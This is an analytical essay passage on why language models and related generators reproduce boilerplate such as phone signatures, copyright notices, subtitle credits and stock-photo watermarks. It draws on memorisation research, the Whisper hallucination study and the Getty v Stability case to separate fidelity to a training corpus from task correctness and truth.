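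This seems the best route from the weak form to the strong form, but it does not establish the strong one. As with the woman who has two devices, a model can treat being on a phone as a circumstance in which the sender types the line, without representing the phone as having added it. Telling these possibilities apart requires either testing the model on inputs that are rare in the corpus, where the two accounts lead to different predictions, or examining its internal activations.

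A model can also represent how documents are produced without matching the corpus in its output. For example, an assistant that never ends an email with a phone signature may still have an internal distinction between writers and mail apps, left over from its training as a base model.

### The dispute over internal simulation

Some critics read the simulator view as a claim about a model's internals and rejected it. They take simulating a process to mean working out how it develops step by step, and they doubt that a language model does this for the process behind its training data. Their clearest counterexample is a document in which a hash comes before the text it belongs to. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and recovering the text from it is practically impossible. Whoever made the document started with the text, computed the hash and then placed the hash first. A model processes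 the hash before the text, so it cannot arrive at the text by repeating those steps in the order of the page.

Inserted text provides a more ordinary example. Many blogs print a label such as "4 min read" above an article. The program that adds the label counts the words of the finished article, but a model generating the page has to produce the label first. This need not make its predictions any worse, because

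p(label) × p(article | label) = p(article) × p(label | article).

Both sides give the same probability for the whole document, although the left-hand side follows the order of the page and the right-hand side follows the order of production. A model can predict a label from the headline and then generate an article whose length fits the label. Its pages may match the corpus perfectly even though it works in the opposite order to the publishing system.

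Critics add that people do not imitate one another purely by simulation either. An actor in a historical film thinks about the period and about which scenes will be hard to perform, while the character thinks about neither. A model might similarly produce a convincing email in a way that has little in common with how a sender and her phone produce one.

Defenders mostly reply that they never claimed otherwise. For them, the simulation is the text as it grows token by token, and how the model computes each token is a separate question. One defender compares a language model to DeepMind's weather forecasting system, GraphCast. Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into many cells and calculate how these interact, whereas GraphCast uses regularities it learned from past weather and doesn't model the atmosphere in that detail. Another defender offers a rule of thumb for base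 models, which is to work out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far, then predict what that process would produce next. This defender admits that the rule sometimes fails, for example when the process involves arithmetic the model can't do.

The defenders seem to be right about what the simulator view claims. The view defines a simulator by its training objective and the text it generates. Its proponents acknowledge that a prompt usually gives far too little information to identify the real process behind a text, and that different rules may predict the training data equally well but make different predictions elsewhere. Some of their language does invite the stronger interpretation, especially when they describe training as an incentive to reverse-engineer the physics of the data. But this physics consists of regularities in how text continues.

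This defence makes the simulator view less useful against the misattribution reading. The most natural version of that reading is about a model's internals, so a view that makes no claim about internals cannot refute it. The simulator view supports the weak form of the claim, but the strong form needs separate evidence.

### How closely outputs match a corpus

The weak form can at least be tested directly, by comparing what models generate with the text they are meant to resemble. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, did this with English Wikipedia, news articles and "Explain Like I'm 5" (ELI5), a forum where people ask for simple explanations. They gave models the first 256 words of each Wikipedia article, the first 180 words of each news article, or just the title of each ELI5 thread, and had them generate the rest. They compared the regenerated texts with the originals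 on reading difficulty and four measures of sentence structure, such as how deeply phrases are nested.

For the Llama models, the regenerated text was less varied than the original in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and domain. The exception was nesting depth in ELI5. Where the human texts had a long tail of unusually complex cases, the models usually produced fewer of them. The texts also differed in average length, as the table shows.

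| Words per text | Human | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 535 | 718 | 941 | 765 |
| Wikipedia | 442 | 821 | not reported | 1,076 |
| ELI5 | 1,047 | not reported | 311 | 200 |

Sentence lengths were much closer, averaging 24.6 words in human news and 25.6 in Llama 2's output. Models can therefore match a corpus well on some properties and poorly on others, so it is risky to infer the frequency of footers from a good match on another property.

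Reading difficulty rose for Wikipedia and fell for ELI5, so the averages did not converge on a neutral middle style. Ju and colleagues conclude that the models have some notion of each domain but tend to exaggerate it. They also noticed habits that the originals lacked. In encyclopedia articles, Llama 2 wrote concluding paragraphs, one of which praised the letter A as important and versatile, and made value judgments that Wikipedia's guidelines forbid. In news stories, the Llama models inserted quotations attributed to famous people.

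These results count against an exact version of the weak form, at least for assistants. The sampling temperature was 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so the loss of variety does not come from a setting that favours likely tokens. But the study mostly used models that had been further trained to follow instructions, and concluding paragraphs seem typical of assistants, so a base model might match the originals better.

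The study also provides little evidence about inserted text, because Ju and colleagues removed much of it before measuring sentence structure. They dropped sentences of fewer than three words and sentences without a verb, which would delete "Home > News > Local" and most bare copyright lines. "Sent from my iPhone" would probably survive because it has four words and a verb, but it is unlikely to appear in an encyclopedia. A check without these filters showed the same trends in sentence structure, but it did not count boilerplate.

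A more direct test would be to give a base model the openings of real emails that it had not seen in training, sample complete emails at a temperature of 1.0, and count how many contain signatures. With 1,000 samples and a true rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way, which is enough to distinguish 20% from 10% but not from 19%. The comparison emails would need to go through the same extraction and filtering as the training data. Otherwise, having learned the effects of the filters would count against the model.

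### Discussion threads cut down to one post

GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, may be an example of a model learning what an extractor does. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI collected the model's training pages from links in Reddit submissions up to December 2017 with a score of at least 3. It left out Wikipedia and cleaned the rest with undisclosed heuristics. Many of the pages were discussion threads. Someone who looked through a released portion of the data found a thread with only one post left, and got exactly the same result by running the page through newspaper, a Python package for extracting news articles. The package tries to extract only the part of a page that contains the article, so in a thread it keeps a single post and drops the replies.

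Other corpora share the problem. *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021), an open replication of GPT-2's data, describes extracting all its pages with the same package and then removing documents with fewer than 128 tokens. In a corpus made this way, the typical forum post is fairly long and appears without replies.

Log loss rewards a model for learning this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of opening posts on real forums get a reply, but only 5% of the extracted documents include one. A model that predicted replies at the real rate would have an average loss of 3.16 bits at the end of each post, while one that predicted them 5% of the time would have a loss of 0.29. The second model does better because it has learned that posts in the corpus usually appear without replies, even though most posts on real forums get them.

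If GPT-2 did learn this, it would satisfy the weak form of the claim without needing to satisfy the strong form. The model would reproduce the extractor's effect as though it were a property of forum posts, much as models, on the misattribution reading, reproduce the phone's line as though it were a habit of senders. The extracted posts do contain some clues that text is missing, such as "as Dave said above" in a document that doesn't include Dave's post. A model could learn from these clues that posts belong to conversations, and still correctly predict that the rest of the conversation will not appear.

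This evidence concerns the training data, and no one seems to have measured how often GPT-2 leaves a post unanswered. GPT-3's data apparently had the same problem to some extent, yet one user reported that GPT-3 generated plausible discussions among several participants, with usernames and dates. Some threads may have survived extraction, or the model may have generalised from other kinds of dialogue.

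GPT-2 generated imitation Reddit threads for disumbrationist, presumably after further training on real ones. Some comments read "[removed]", and disumbrationist had to explain to readers that no one had removed them. The model had generated the placeholder that Reddit's software displays when a moderator takes a comment down. It sometimes generated the placeholder as a top-level comment too, and disumbrationist filtered those cases out of the examples. Because the placeholder appears where a person's comment would otherwise be, a model that treated it as a very popular comment would emit it as often as a model that treated it as a sign of a moderator's decision.

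## Templates reproduced without any view of who wrote them

On the stored-template reading, a model emits a piece of boilerplate because the same string often followed similar cues in its training data. The cue for Reddit's "[removed]" placeholder is the point where a comment would begin, and the cue for a phone signature is the end of a short email. The model could emit either string without representing a sender, a mail app or any other source of the text, and without treating "[removed]" as a comment or a moderator's decision.

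This reading assumes the least of the three, so anyone defending either of the others must show that a model does more than repeat. Ippolito (2021), in *Understanding the Limitations of Using Large Language Models for Text Generation*, warns that memorisation leads people to credit language models with generalising when they are only repeating. In one of the thesis's examples, GPT-3 continued the first sentence of *Harry Potter* with the book's first several paragraphs.

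### Memorisation and extraction

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a piece of training data if it has stored that data in some form in its weights, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces the stored text in its output. Cooper adds that a model may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

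A short match between output and training data is weak evidence of memorisation, because the model may have produced the phrase because it is common or copied it from the prompt. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper applies this standard to a paper reporting that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The paper counted any run of five words that appeared both in the book and in any of a large number of generated passages. A model can easily produce a phrase like "two cups on the table" without having memorised the book.

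"Sent from my iPhone" is only four words long, too short to show by this standard that a model has memorised it. Memorising a string that short is much the same as learning it as a common phrase, and either description is consistent with the stored-template reading. But the good evidence about memorisation concerns longer boilerplate, such as licences and copyright notices, and applies to the phone signature only by analogy.

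To measure extraction, researchers split a passage into a prefix of a tokens and a suffix of j tokens. They give the model the prefix and calculate the probability that it would produce exactly that suffix:

p = p(x_{a+1} | x_1, …, x_a) × … × p(x_{a+j} | x_1, …, x_{a+j−1}).

One pass of the model over the passage gives the probability of each token in the suffix, so no sampling is necessary. The product of these probabilities shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of about 0.5%.

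*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al.) counts a 50-token suffix as extracted if the model's probability of generating it verbatim is at least 0.1%. This requires an average (geometric mean) probability of about 87% per token. The same threshold would be almost meaningless for a phone signature, because a five-token line needs an average of only 25% per token. A model that correctly ended a fifth of its emails with the signature would be at 200 times the threshold.

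### How repetition leads to copying

Some strings appear many times in training corpora. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) reported that one 61-word passage of wedding advice appeared 61,036 times in C4's training set and another 61 times in its validation set. The passage includes the phrase "the current trends in the field of that make you more inspired". A noun seems to be missing after "of", perhaps because a program left a slot in its template empty.

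"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compares 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. After two passes through the original data, 1.57% of generated tokens were in runs of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this to 0.26%, and removing repeated 50-token strings reduced it to 0.17%. When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, the model trained on the original data closely reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time.

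Both readings predict this result. It would follow if models store frequent strings, and it would also follow from faithful modelling, because log loss rewards a model for matching its training corpus and deduplication changes that corpus. The absolute rates are more informative. In the original C4, 7.18% of tokens were in a 50-token string that occurred more than once, while copied strings of any kind made up less than 2% of the model's output. The model therefore produced long repeated strings less often than the corpus contains them. However, most groups of near-duplicates in C4 had only two members, so the average is weak evidence about strings with thousands of copies.

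Deduplication seems to help least with the most repeated strings. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication reduced the share of sequences that models memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% among those with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. It made no difference above about 100 copies, probably because any practical method misses some copies.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the researchers picked 1,800 samples of GPT-2's output that looked memorised and confirmed with OpenAI that 604 contained memorised text. Of these, 54 were licences, terms of use or copyright notices, and 11 were web forms, including menu items. Because the samples were selected this way, the counts don't show how often GPT-2 emits legal notices in ordinary use. By letting the model continue, the researchers recovered the full MIT licence, a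 standard software licence.

The largest GPT-2 model also produced every web address of a certain form that occurred at least 33 times in its training data, even though all the occurrences were in a single document. A fairly small number of repetitions can therefore be enough. Reproduction also depended on the prompt. The researchers found some samples by prompting GPT-2 with text from the internet, but they could not reliably reproduce any of these from the same prompt. When they supplied everything that came before the memorised passage, GPT-2 reproduced nearly all of them with high probability.

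GPT-2 also reproduced source code exactly, but almost never with its authorship notice, which usually comes before the code or in a separate file. Models generate text forwards, so one that starts in the middle of a file won't produce the top of it. This is a simpler explanation than the model having lost track of who wrote the code. Deduplication can also separate text from its source. Lee and colleagues point out that attributions often recur across documents, so a program that deletes repeated strings may delete the attribution and leave the content.

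### Copyright notices in books published after training

The best recent evidence comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The researchers measured memorisation along the whole length of a book with a sliding window. They took 100 tokens from the start of the file, used the first 50 as the prefix and calculated the probability that the model would produce the other 50, the suffix. Then they moved ten characters forward and repeated this. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 windows. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix with a probability above the chosen threshold. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book was 91% even at a threshold of 1%.

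A high figure like this is convincing only if the method gives a low one where memorisation is impossible. As a negative control, the researchers ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after the release of all 14 models in the study. For one of these, Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, they also varied the prefix from 25 to 800 tokens to test whether a long enough prompt can make a model produce any given text.

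*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that, apart from the copyright notice, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the novel was 0% at every prefix length. With prefixes of 200 tokens or more, the most likely suffix outside the notice had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion. Four other models did no better on the novel's own text.

A second control used Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. When tested on the story collection *This Is How You Lose Her*, it reproduced only the copyright notice.

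The model can reproduce the copyright notice, which comes from a publisher's template, but not the novel's own sentences. On the stored-template reading, the model has memorised the notice because thousands of other books contain it, and the first few words are enough to prompt the rest. The faithful-modelling reading explains the result equally well, since anyone who understood how books are produced would expect a new novel to carry an old copyright notice but could not guess its new sentences. The misattribution reading is also possible, because a model might treat the notice as something that all novelists write at the front of their books.

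The other exceptions in the control books slightly favour the stored-template reading. *Careless People*, a memoir, opens with the lines from *The Great Gatsby* that gave it its title, and Llama 3.1 70B produced the rest of the quotation with a probability of 2.8%. Another of the 2025 books contains a Bible verse that the models could complete. An author chose the epigraph and a publisher supplied the notice, but both passed the test because their text occurs in many other places. Passing is therefore evidence that a string is frequent, but not evidence of how the model represents its source.

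### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides memorisation by language models into three kinds, by analogy with human memory. A model recites text it has seen many times, as people recite a prayer. It reconstructs text by remembering a pattern and filling in the gaps. It recollects text it has seen only a few times and could not have worked out from a pattern.

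The study used the Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a public corpus. It counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages with more than five copies in the corpus were classed as recitation, those that repeat a short phrase or count upwards in regular steps as reconstruction, and the rest as recollection. The table shows the number of memorised passages in each category for the smallest and largest models.

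| Category | 70 million parameters | 12 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

Recitation accounts for about 84% of the passages that the largest model memorised. According to Prashanth and colleagues, the recited prose is largely web page boilerplate, religious texts, and licences and other legal language. One example is a blogger's description of his site as a regular guy's view of "life, food, cocktails, fitness, and fun", which occurs 52 times. He presumably wrote it once, and his blogging software then added it to page after page. Repetition beyond five copies made little difference to whether a model memorised a passage, which fits the idea that a model either has a string or lacks it.

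These figures seem to favour fixed strings over patterns with gaps, but this is partly a result of how the paper defines its categories. It describes reconstruction as filling in boilerplate templates, yet its test detects only repetition and counting. A copyright notice with a new year and publisher would count as recitation if it had enough copies, and otherwise as recollection. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that their two patterns are not a complete list, and that much of the recollected code follows other templates. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) includes guessing among the classes it tests, which might suit short, predictable strings better than any of the original three.

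Prashanth and colleagues also report that reconstruction's share of memorised text rose suddenly near the end of training, from 3.0% to 4.1%. But the counts in their paper give a final share of 2.9%, so the jump may be an arithmetic error. They suggest that the largest model may have learned to generalise more complex templates at that stage. If the jump is real and their explanation is right, it would be direct evidence against fixed strings.

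### Filling in the slots

Much boilerplate changes some of its words from copy to copy, so it is not a fixed string. Lee and colleagues observed that many near-duplicates in C4 were computer-generated pages that differed only in details such as names, places and dates. One is an advertisement for flights from Halifax to Basel, which gives the departure country as Canada and ends with a line about looking forward to Switzerland. Another uses the same sentences for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik, with the USA as the departure country. A model that had stored only the first advertisement would wrongly name Switzerland as the destination country for flights to Dubrovnik.

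The tests on copyright notices reveal little about slots, because the probability of a suffix combines two things:

p = p(fixed words) × p(slot values),

where each factor is conditional on the text before it. Suppose that a 50-token suffix has 49 fixed tokens, each with a probability of 98%, and one token for the year. The fixed tokens together have a probability of 0.98^49, or about 37%. A model that gives the correct year a probability of 90% then gives the suffix 33%, and one that gives it 1% gives the suffix 0.37%. Both pass the 0.1% threshold, although only the first is any good at filling in the year. A suffix that included a book's ISBN, the number that identifies an edition, would fail. Even five unpredictable digits would reduce the probability by a factor of 100,000. And because the window moves only ten characters at a time, some prefixes already contain the year, so the model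 has no slot to fill.

The year is also a poor test in a book published after training, because a fixed string would supply a past year, and so would a model that sensibly estimated the date from everything it had seen. Publishers' details are a better test. Phi 4 produced publishers' addresses as well as notices, and a single string cannot supply the right address for several publishers. A collection of strings could, though, if a publisher's name cued each one.

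The family-crest questions described earlier are good evidence against the view that models store only fixed strings, because a model completed them without exact copies in its training data. It had presumably learned the wording from pages about other families and copied the surname from the preceding text.

A defender of the stored-template reading can reply that a template may have slots, which a model may have learned to fill. This extension is reasonable, since the model still need not represent a writer or a program. But filling slots requires more than reproducing stored text, and how much more depends on the slot.

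| Slot | Where the right value comes from | What a model needs besides the fixed words |
|---|---|---|
| Surname in the family-crest questions | earlier on the page | a way to copy it |
| Season in a list of football seasons | the previous entry | a way to count |
| Destination country in a flight advertisement | the airport's location | knowledge of geography |
| "4 min read" above an article | a program that counts words | a link between the label and the article's length |
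| Year in a news site's footer | the date of the crawl | an estimate of that date, or a habit of choosing a later year than the byline's |

In the football example from Prashanth and colleagues, the largest Pythia model reproduced a list of seasons of the Turkish Third Football League, each a year after the last, although that part of the list occurs only once in the corpus. The model may have worked out the seasons by counting or memorised them from that one occurrence.

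The last two rows of the table come closest to testing whether a model represents software, because a program calculates the value. A model that filled in many such slots correctly would have learned a good deal about regularities in how documents are produced, which would make the bare stored-template reading hard to maintain. This would not establish the strong form of the faithful-modelling reading, because a model could know which year follows "Copyright" in a footer without attributing the words to anyone or anything.

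A model sometimes has to leave a template's slot empty to predict its corpus well. Pythia memorised an encyclopedia entry on Revava, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, that includes the words "In it had a population of." The year and the number are missing, most likely because whatever converted the page to text dropped them. A person who understood the sentence would want to supply both, but a model that did so would predict the corpus less well.

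The entry occurs only twice in the corpus, so Prashanth and colleagues class it as recollection, and the model may have stored it with its gaps. But entries on other settlements probably have the same gaps, and the model may have learned the broken sentence from them. One could test this by giving the model the opening of a similar entry about a place absent from its training data and seeing whether it leaves out the population.

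## When accurate prediction still gives a wrong output

Pythia's entry on Revava reproduces the corpus exactly, including its gaps, and doesn't help a reader who wants to know the settlement's population. Whether the model has made an error depends on whether we judge the entry by its match to the corpus or by its usefulness to the reader.

Three standards matter here. Fidelity to the corpus means giving each continuation the probability it has in the training data, which log loss rewards. Correctness at a task means producing what the user needs, such as a record of the words spoken in a meeting. Truth means that the claims in the text match the facts.

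An output can match the corpus, be true, or do what the user asked, and it can meet any one of these standards while failing another. A transcript of a politician's lie can be accurate even though the statement is false. A model asked to clean up a scan does the task when it changes "rnayor" to "mayor", though this departs from its corpus. Defenders of the faithful-modelling reading usually judge an output by whether it matches the corpus, while people who complain about a stray footer apply one of the other standards. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether an output is a mistake even when they agree about what the model did.

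None of the standards mentions who wrote the text. A model might represent the origin of every line correctly and still add an unwanted footer, so a wrong output alone is not evidence of misattribution.

### Subtitles for recordings without speech

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, generates a transcript token by token, much as a language model does, but with a recording in its context. If nobody speaks in the recording, the correct transcript is empty. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested how often large-v3 produces text anyway.

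The researchers assembled 301,317 files from four public sound collections, together with artificial noise and silence. They used the collections' tags to remove anything that might include speech, other human voices or singing. They also removed all music, because the tags did not reliably separate songs from instrumental pieces. They set the language to English and the temperature to zero, which makes the model output the most likely token at each step.

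Whisper produced text for 121,378 of the files, or 40.3%. The table gives some of the outputs, as shares of those that contained text.

| Output | Share | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% | anyone speaking |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% | a video's presenter |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% | a video's presenter |
| meow | 0.48% | a caption for a cat |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.46% | a subtitler |
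| hello everyone welcome to my channel | 0.02% | a video's presenter |

Whisper produced "Thanks for watching" for about 4% of all the files, and a credit to Amara, a website where volunteers subtitle videos, for roughly 560 of them. Barański and colleagues counted any output with letters or digits as a hallucination, which seems too strict, since "meow" could be a correct transcription of a cat. "Thank you" is weak evidence of video boilerplate because people say it everywhere, but the sign-offs and the credit are stronger evidence. The researchers infer from the phrases themselves that the pattern comes largely from Whisper's training on video transcriptions.

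The credit in Whisper's transcript may come from subtitlers who use the applause or few silent seconds at the end of a video to name the people who did the work. A model that predicts subtitle files well should expect a credit there. But nobody in the recording says it, so the transcript is wrong. By convention, a line in a transcript is something a person said, so Whisper's output attributes the subtitler's credit to a speaker, whatever the model represents internally.

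The study does not establish that these outputs are faithful to the corpus, though. Suppose 10% of the silent stretches in the training data carry a credit and the rest carry nothing. A perfectly faithful model would give the credit a probability of 10%, and at a temperature of zero it would always output nothing. Whisper produced text in 40.3% of the files, so in each of those it must have given some first word a higher probability than an empty transcript. Perhaps subtitle files often put text over sounds like rain or machinery, or perhaps Whisper predicts badly when the audio contains nothing else.

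Another experiment suggests that the stock phrases at least reflect the model's predictions, rather than accidents of how a program picks the words. Barański and colleagues added sounds to 80 speech recordings and varied the beam size, which is the number of candidate transcripts the program keeps while it searches for a likely one. With a beam size of 1, they detected hallucinations in 19.5% of the files, and about a quarter of those involved a phrase from their list of common ones. With a beam size of 5, they detected hallucinations in 28.2% of the files, and just over half of those involved a listed phrase. The share of files with a stock phrase thus rose from about 5% to about 15% as the program searched more widely for a probable transcript.

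The particular sound seems to matter less. When the researchers cut or extended 200 files to various lengths, between 18% and 31% of the new versions that produced any text gave the same text as the original file. Much of the output evidently comes from what Whisper has learned about transcripts in general.

Whisper's users can correct many of these errors without retraining it. One method deletes repeated phrases and anything on the list from the finished transcript. On a new set of recordings, this reduced the word error rate from 104.8% to 17.1%. (The rate counts extra words as errors, so it can exceed 100%.) Another method uses a program called SileroVAD to find the speech first and passes only that to Whisper. This reduced the rate to 8.0%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 6.5%.

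The list leaves out "thank you", the most common false output, because speakers say it too often for a filter to delete it safely. Even "thanks for watching" is correct when a presenter says it. The task requires distinguishing phrases that someone said from false outputs, which a list of phrases cannot do.

### A technique that does not exist

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two unrelated errors. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 then used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, apparently as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ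 by a single dot.

Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn papers, credits the column explanation to Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent research. He offered it as speculation about a two-column article from 1959.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced it, but GPT-2 and BERT, an earlier Google model, did not. For a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained it. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both released in 2024, but these results don't show whether newer models still make it. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

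The choice of prompt matters. If a model's corpus contains the faulty scan, completing a snippet of that scan with the faulty phrase is accurate prediction, as with the missing population of Revava. The completion does not show that the model treats the phrase as the name of a method.

The same completion would be much harder to defend in the methods section of a new paper. Suppose a corpus has 20 papers that mention vegetative electron microscopy and 200,000 that mention scanning electron microscopy. After "We examined the samples by", a faithful model would give the nonsense phrase about one ten-thousandth of the probability of the real one. A model that often produced it there would be predicting the corpus badly as well as writing something false. A faithful model would produce the phrase mainly when the prompt resembles one of the few faulty papers, as a draft about bacterial cell walls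 might.

The scanned phrase nevertheless fits the misattribution reading better than a footer does. When a model puts "All rights reserved" at the bottom of a page, the line has the same function as in the corpus, so the output need not involve any misattribution. The scanned phrase had no function in the corpus, because nobody chose those three words or meant anything by them. To use it in a new sentence about an experiment, a model has to treat a digitisation error as something scientists write. A model that represented the phrase as a digitisation error would predict it in badly scanned pages, among other broken-off sentences, and not in clean modern prose.

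Scientists, or people posing as them, did come to use the phrase, and by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. A model that learned the phrase from these papers correctly predicts that it appears in methods sections, even though the papers were wrong to use it. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so it could have learned the phrase from the earlier Iranian papers as well as from the scan. Telling these sources apart would require a model trained on the scan but none of the papers, and a prompt that did not come from the scan.

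For a while, people disagreed about whether the phrase was even wrong. A spokesperson for the publisher Elsevier told Retraction Watch that a journal's editor had accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, and Magazinov mocked the idea that such cellulose was a vegetative structure. Elsevier eventually issued a correction. If other researchers had adopted the editor's definition, the phrase would have gained a meaning, and some later sentences containing it would have been true.

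### Watermarks on generated pictures

Getty Images, a photo agency, watermarks the pictures on its website with a grey banner that carries its name and the photographer's. Customers who buy a licence get a copy without the banner. Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, learned from pictures collected from the web, and some of its output has a Getty watermark. Stable Diffusion generates images from text prompts and does not predict words, so it is only an analogy for a language model, but the evidence is unusually detailed because Getty sued Stability.

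In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice reported that both sides' technical experts agreed that the watermark appears because the model learned from images that had it. They also agreed that its likelihood depends on the prompt and on how often the watermark occurs in the training data. The watermarked images probably had to be varied, because a model that saw one of them many times would memorise the whole picture.

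Some people got watermarks without asking for anything like a press photograph. One user's prompt was "photo of two girls hugging". Another asked for a Japanese temple garden and reported that about half the images had something like Getty's grey stamp, and that an instruction to avoid text partly removed it.

The watermarks were imperfect copies. In the clearer examples from ordinary users, the agency's name was readable but the photographer's was an illegible smear. The photographer's name is like a slot in a text template.

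One image from Getty's own tests has a pattern of watermarks from iStock, Getty's stock-image site, some of them partly hidden behind spaceships. A program adds a watermark on top of a finished picture, so nothing in the picture should cover it. The generator drew the watermarks as though they were objects in the scene, as one would expect if it did not separate the picture from the overlay. However, this is a single image, and the generator sometimes makes other drawing errors, such as giving people extra limbs, so it may simply have got the layers wrong.

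In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found it likely that at least one British user had seen a watermark from versions 1 and 2 of the model, but found no evidence of this for the later versions, SD XL and 1.6. She held that Stability had infringed the iStock trade marks with version 1, when users accessed it through Stability's own services, and the Getty marks with version 2.1. These findings rest on a few specific images, and she considered it impossible to know how many similar ones users had generated. She rejected the claim that the watermarks harmed or exploited the reputation of Getty's marks.

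The judge's reasoning about what users would infer from the watermarks bears on how to decide whether an output is true. Technically skilled users mostly understood that the watermarks came from the training data, as their discussions on Reddit show. She still thought a significant proportion of them would assume that Getty had some connection with Stability, such as a licence for the training images. She thought a significant proportion of the users of DreamStudio, Stability's simplest web service, would assume either a connection of this kind or that the picture itself came from Getty. One person wrote to Getty to ask whether images with an iStock watermark were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed its material. Getty replied that it had no affiliation with the company. The watermark correctly identified the source of images on Getty's website but misidentified the source of the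 generated ones.

Better filtering of the training images probably stopped most watermarks from appearing in Stability's generated images. Getty's staff and lawyers searched Discord, Twitter and Reddit, but Getty presented no example of a watermark from an ordinary user of SD XL or version 1.6. The judge inferred that Stability had removed enough watermarked images from the training data, although prompts based on Getty's captions still produced a few watermarks. Stability changed the training data, whereas Whisper's users correct the output. A model trained on images without watermarks can be faithful to its training data and still give users what they want.

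According to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, on 16 December 2025 the judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings but allowed Getty to appeal on secondary copyright infringement. Getty's appeal was still ongoing when Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) appeared.

### Signatures in a user's email

There seems to be no published count of how often assistants add a device signature to an email they draft for someone, so this case is partly hypothetical. But Snoswell and colleagues mention a similar error in retracted papers that contain phrases such as "I am an AI language model". That sentence is true when an assistant generates it in a conversation, but false under a researcher's name, because "I" then refers to the researcher. "Sent from my iPhone" can be false for the same reason, since "my" refers to the person sending the email.

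Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a short email saying she will be late, and the draft ends with a phone signature such as "Sent from my iPhone". Whether the draft is suitable depends on what she does with it.

| Situation | Plausible given the corpus? | Correct for the task? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sends it from a laptop | yes | no | no |
| She sends it from an iPhone that adds its own signature | yes | no, since the line appears twice | yes |
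| She wanted an example of a typical phone email for a class | yes | yes | nobody is claiming anything |

The first situation would be common even if the assistant matched its corpus perfectly. In the invented corpus used earlier, 20% of emails end with the signature, and every one of those signatures is true, because only phones add them. Now suppose that the assistant, with no information about its users' devices, adds the line to 20% of its drafts, and that 40% of users send their drafts from iPhones. Then

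0.2 × 0.6 = 12%

of all drafts contain a false signature. The line is as frequent as in the corpus, but 60% of its uses are now false.

This happens because a model can match how often a line appears without preserving what made the line true. A phone produced each signature in the corpus, but nothing connects the signatures in the assistant's drafts to the user's phone, so they no longer indicate a phone in the way that spots indicate measles in Grice's example. Predicting the corpus better would not help, because the request contains no information about the user's device. The assistant can avoid the false statements only by leaving the line out, which makes its emails less like those in the corpus.

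A false phone signature rarely does much harm, and in Morgan's experiment the line barely affected what readers thought of the sender. Other inserted text could do more harm. A confidentiality notice implies that a company endorses the warning, and a copyright line may attribute rights to a business that does not own them. A user who checks the body of a draft carefully may still skip such lines, as people do in emails they receive.

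### Whether the prompt asked for it

Someone who holds the simulator view can reply that the prompt called for an email, and emails often end this way. On this view, the signature belongs to the sender in the generated text, and the model hasn't made a false statement because it has only produced a realistic document.

This is a good output for a base model that continues the opening of an email, because no user will send the email in their own name and a realistic document is all anyone can expect. It also works for a teacher who wants an example for a class.

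The reply that "the prompt called for it" works much less well for the woman who is running late, because the sender of her email is a real person. Her prompt is evidence about what kind of text is likely to follow, but she also uses it to tell the assistant what she wants. "The prompt called for it" can therefore mean either that the prompt made the signature likely or that she asked for it. To justify the signature, the reply has to show that she asked for it, but it shows only that the prompt made it likely.

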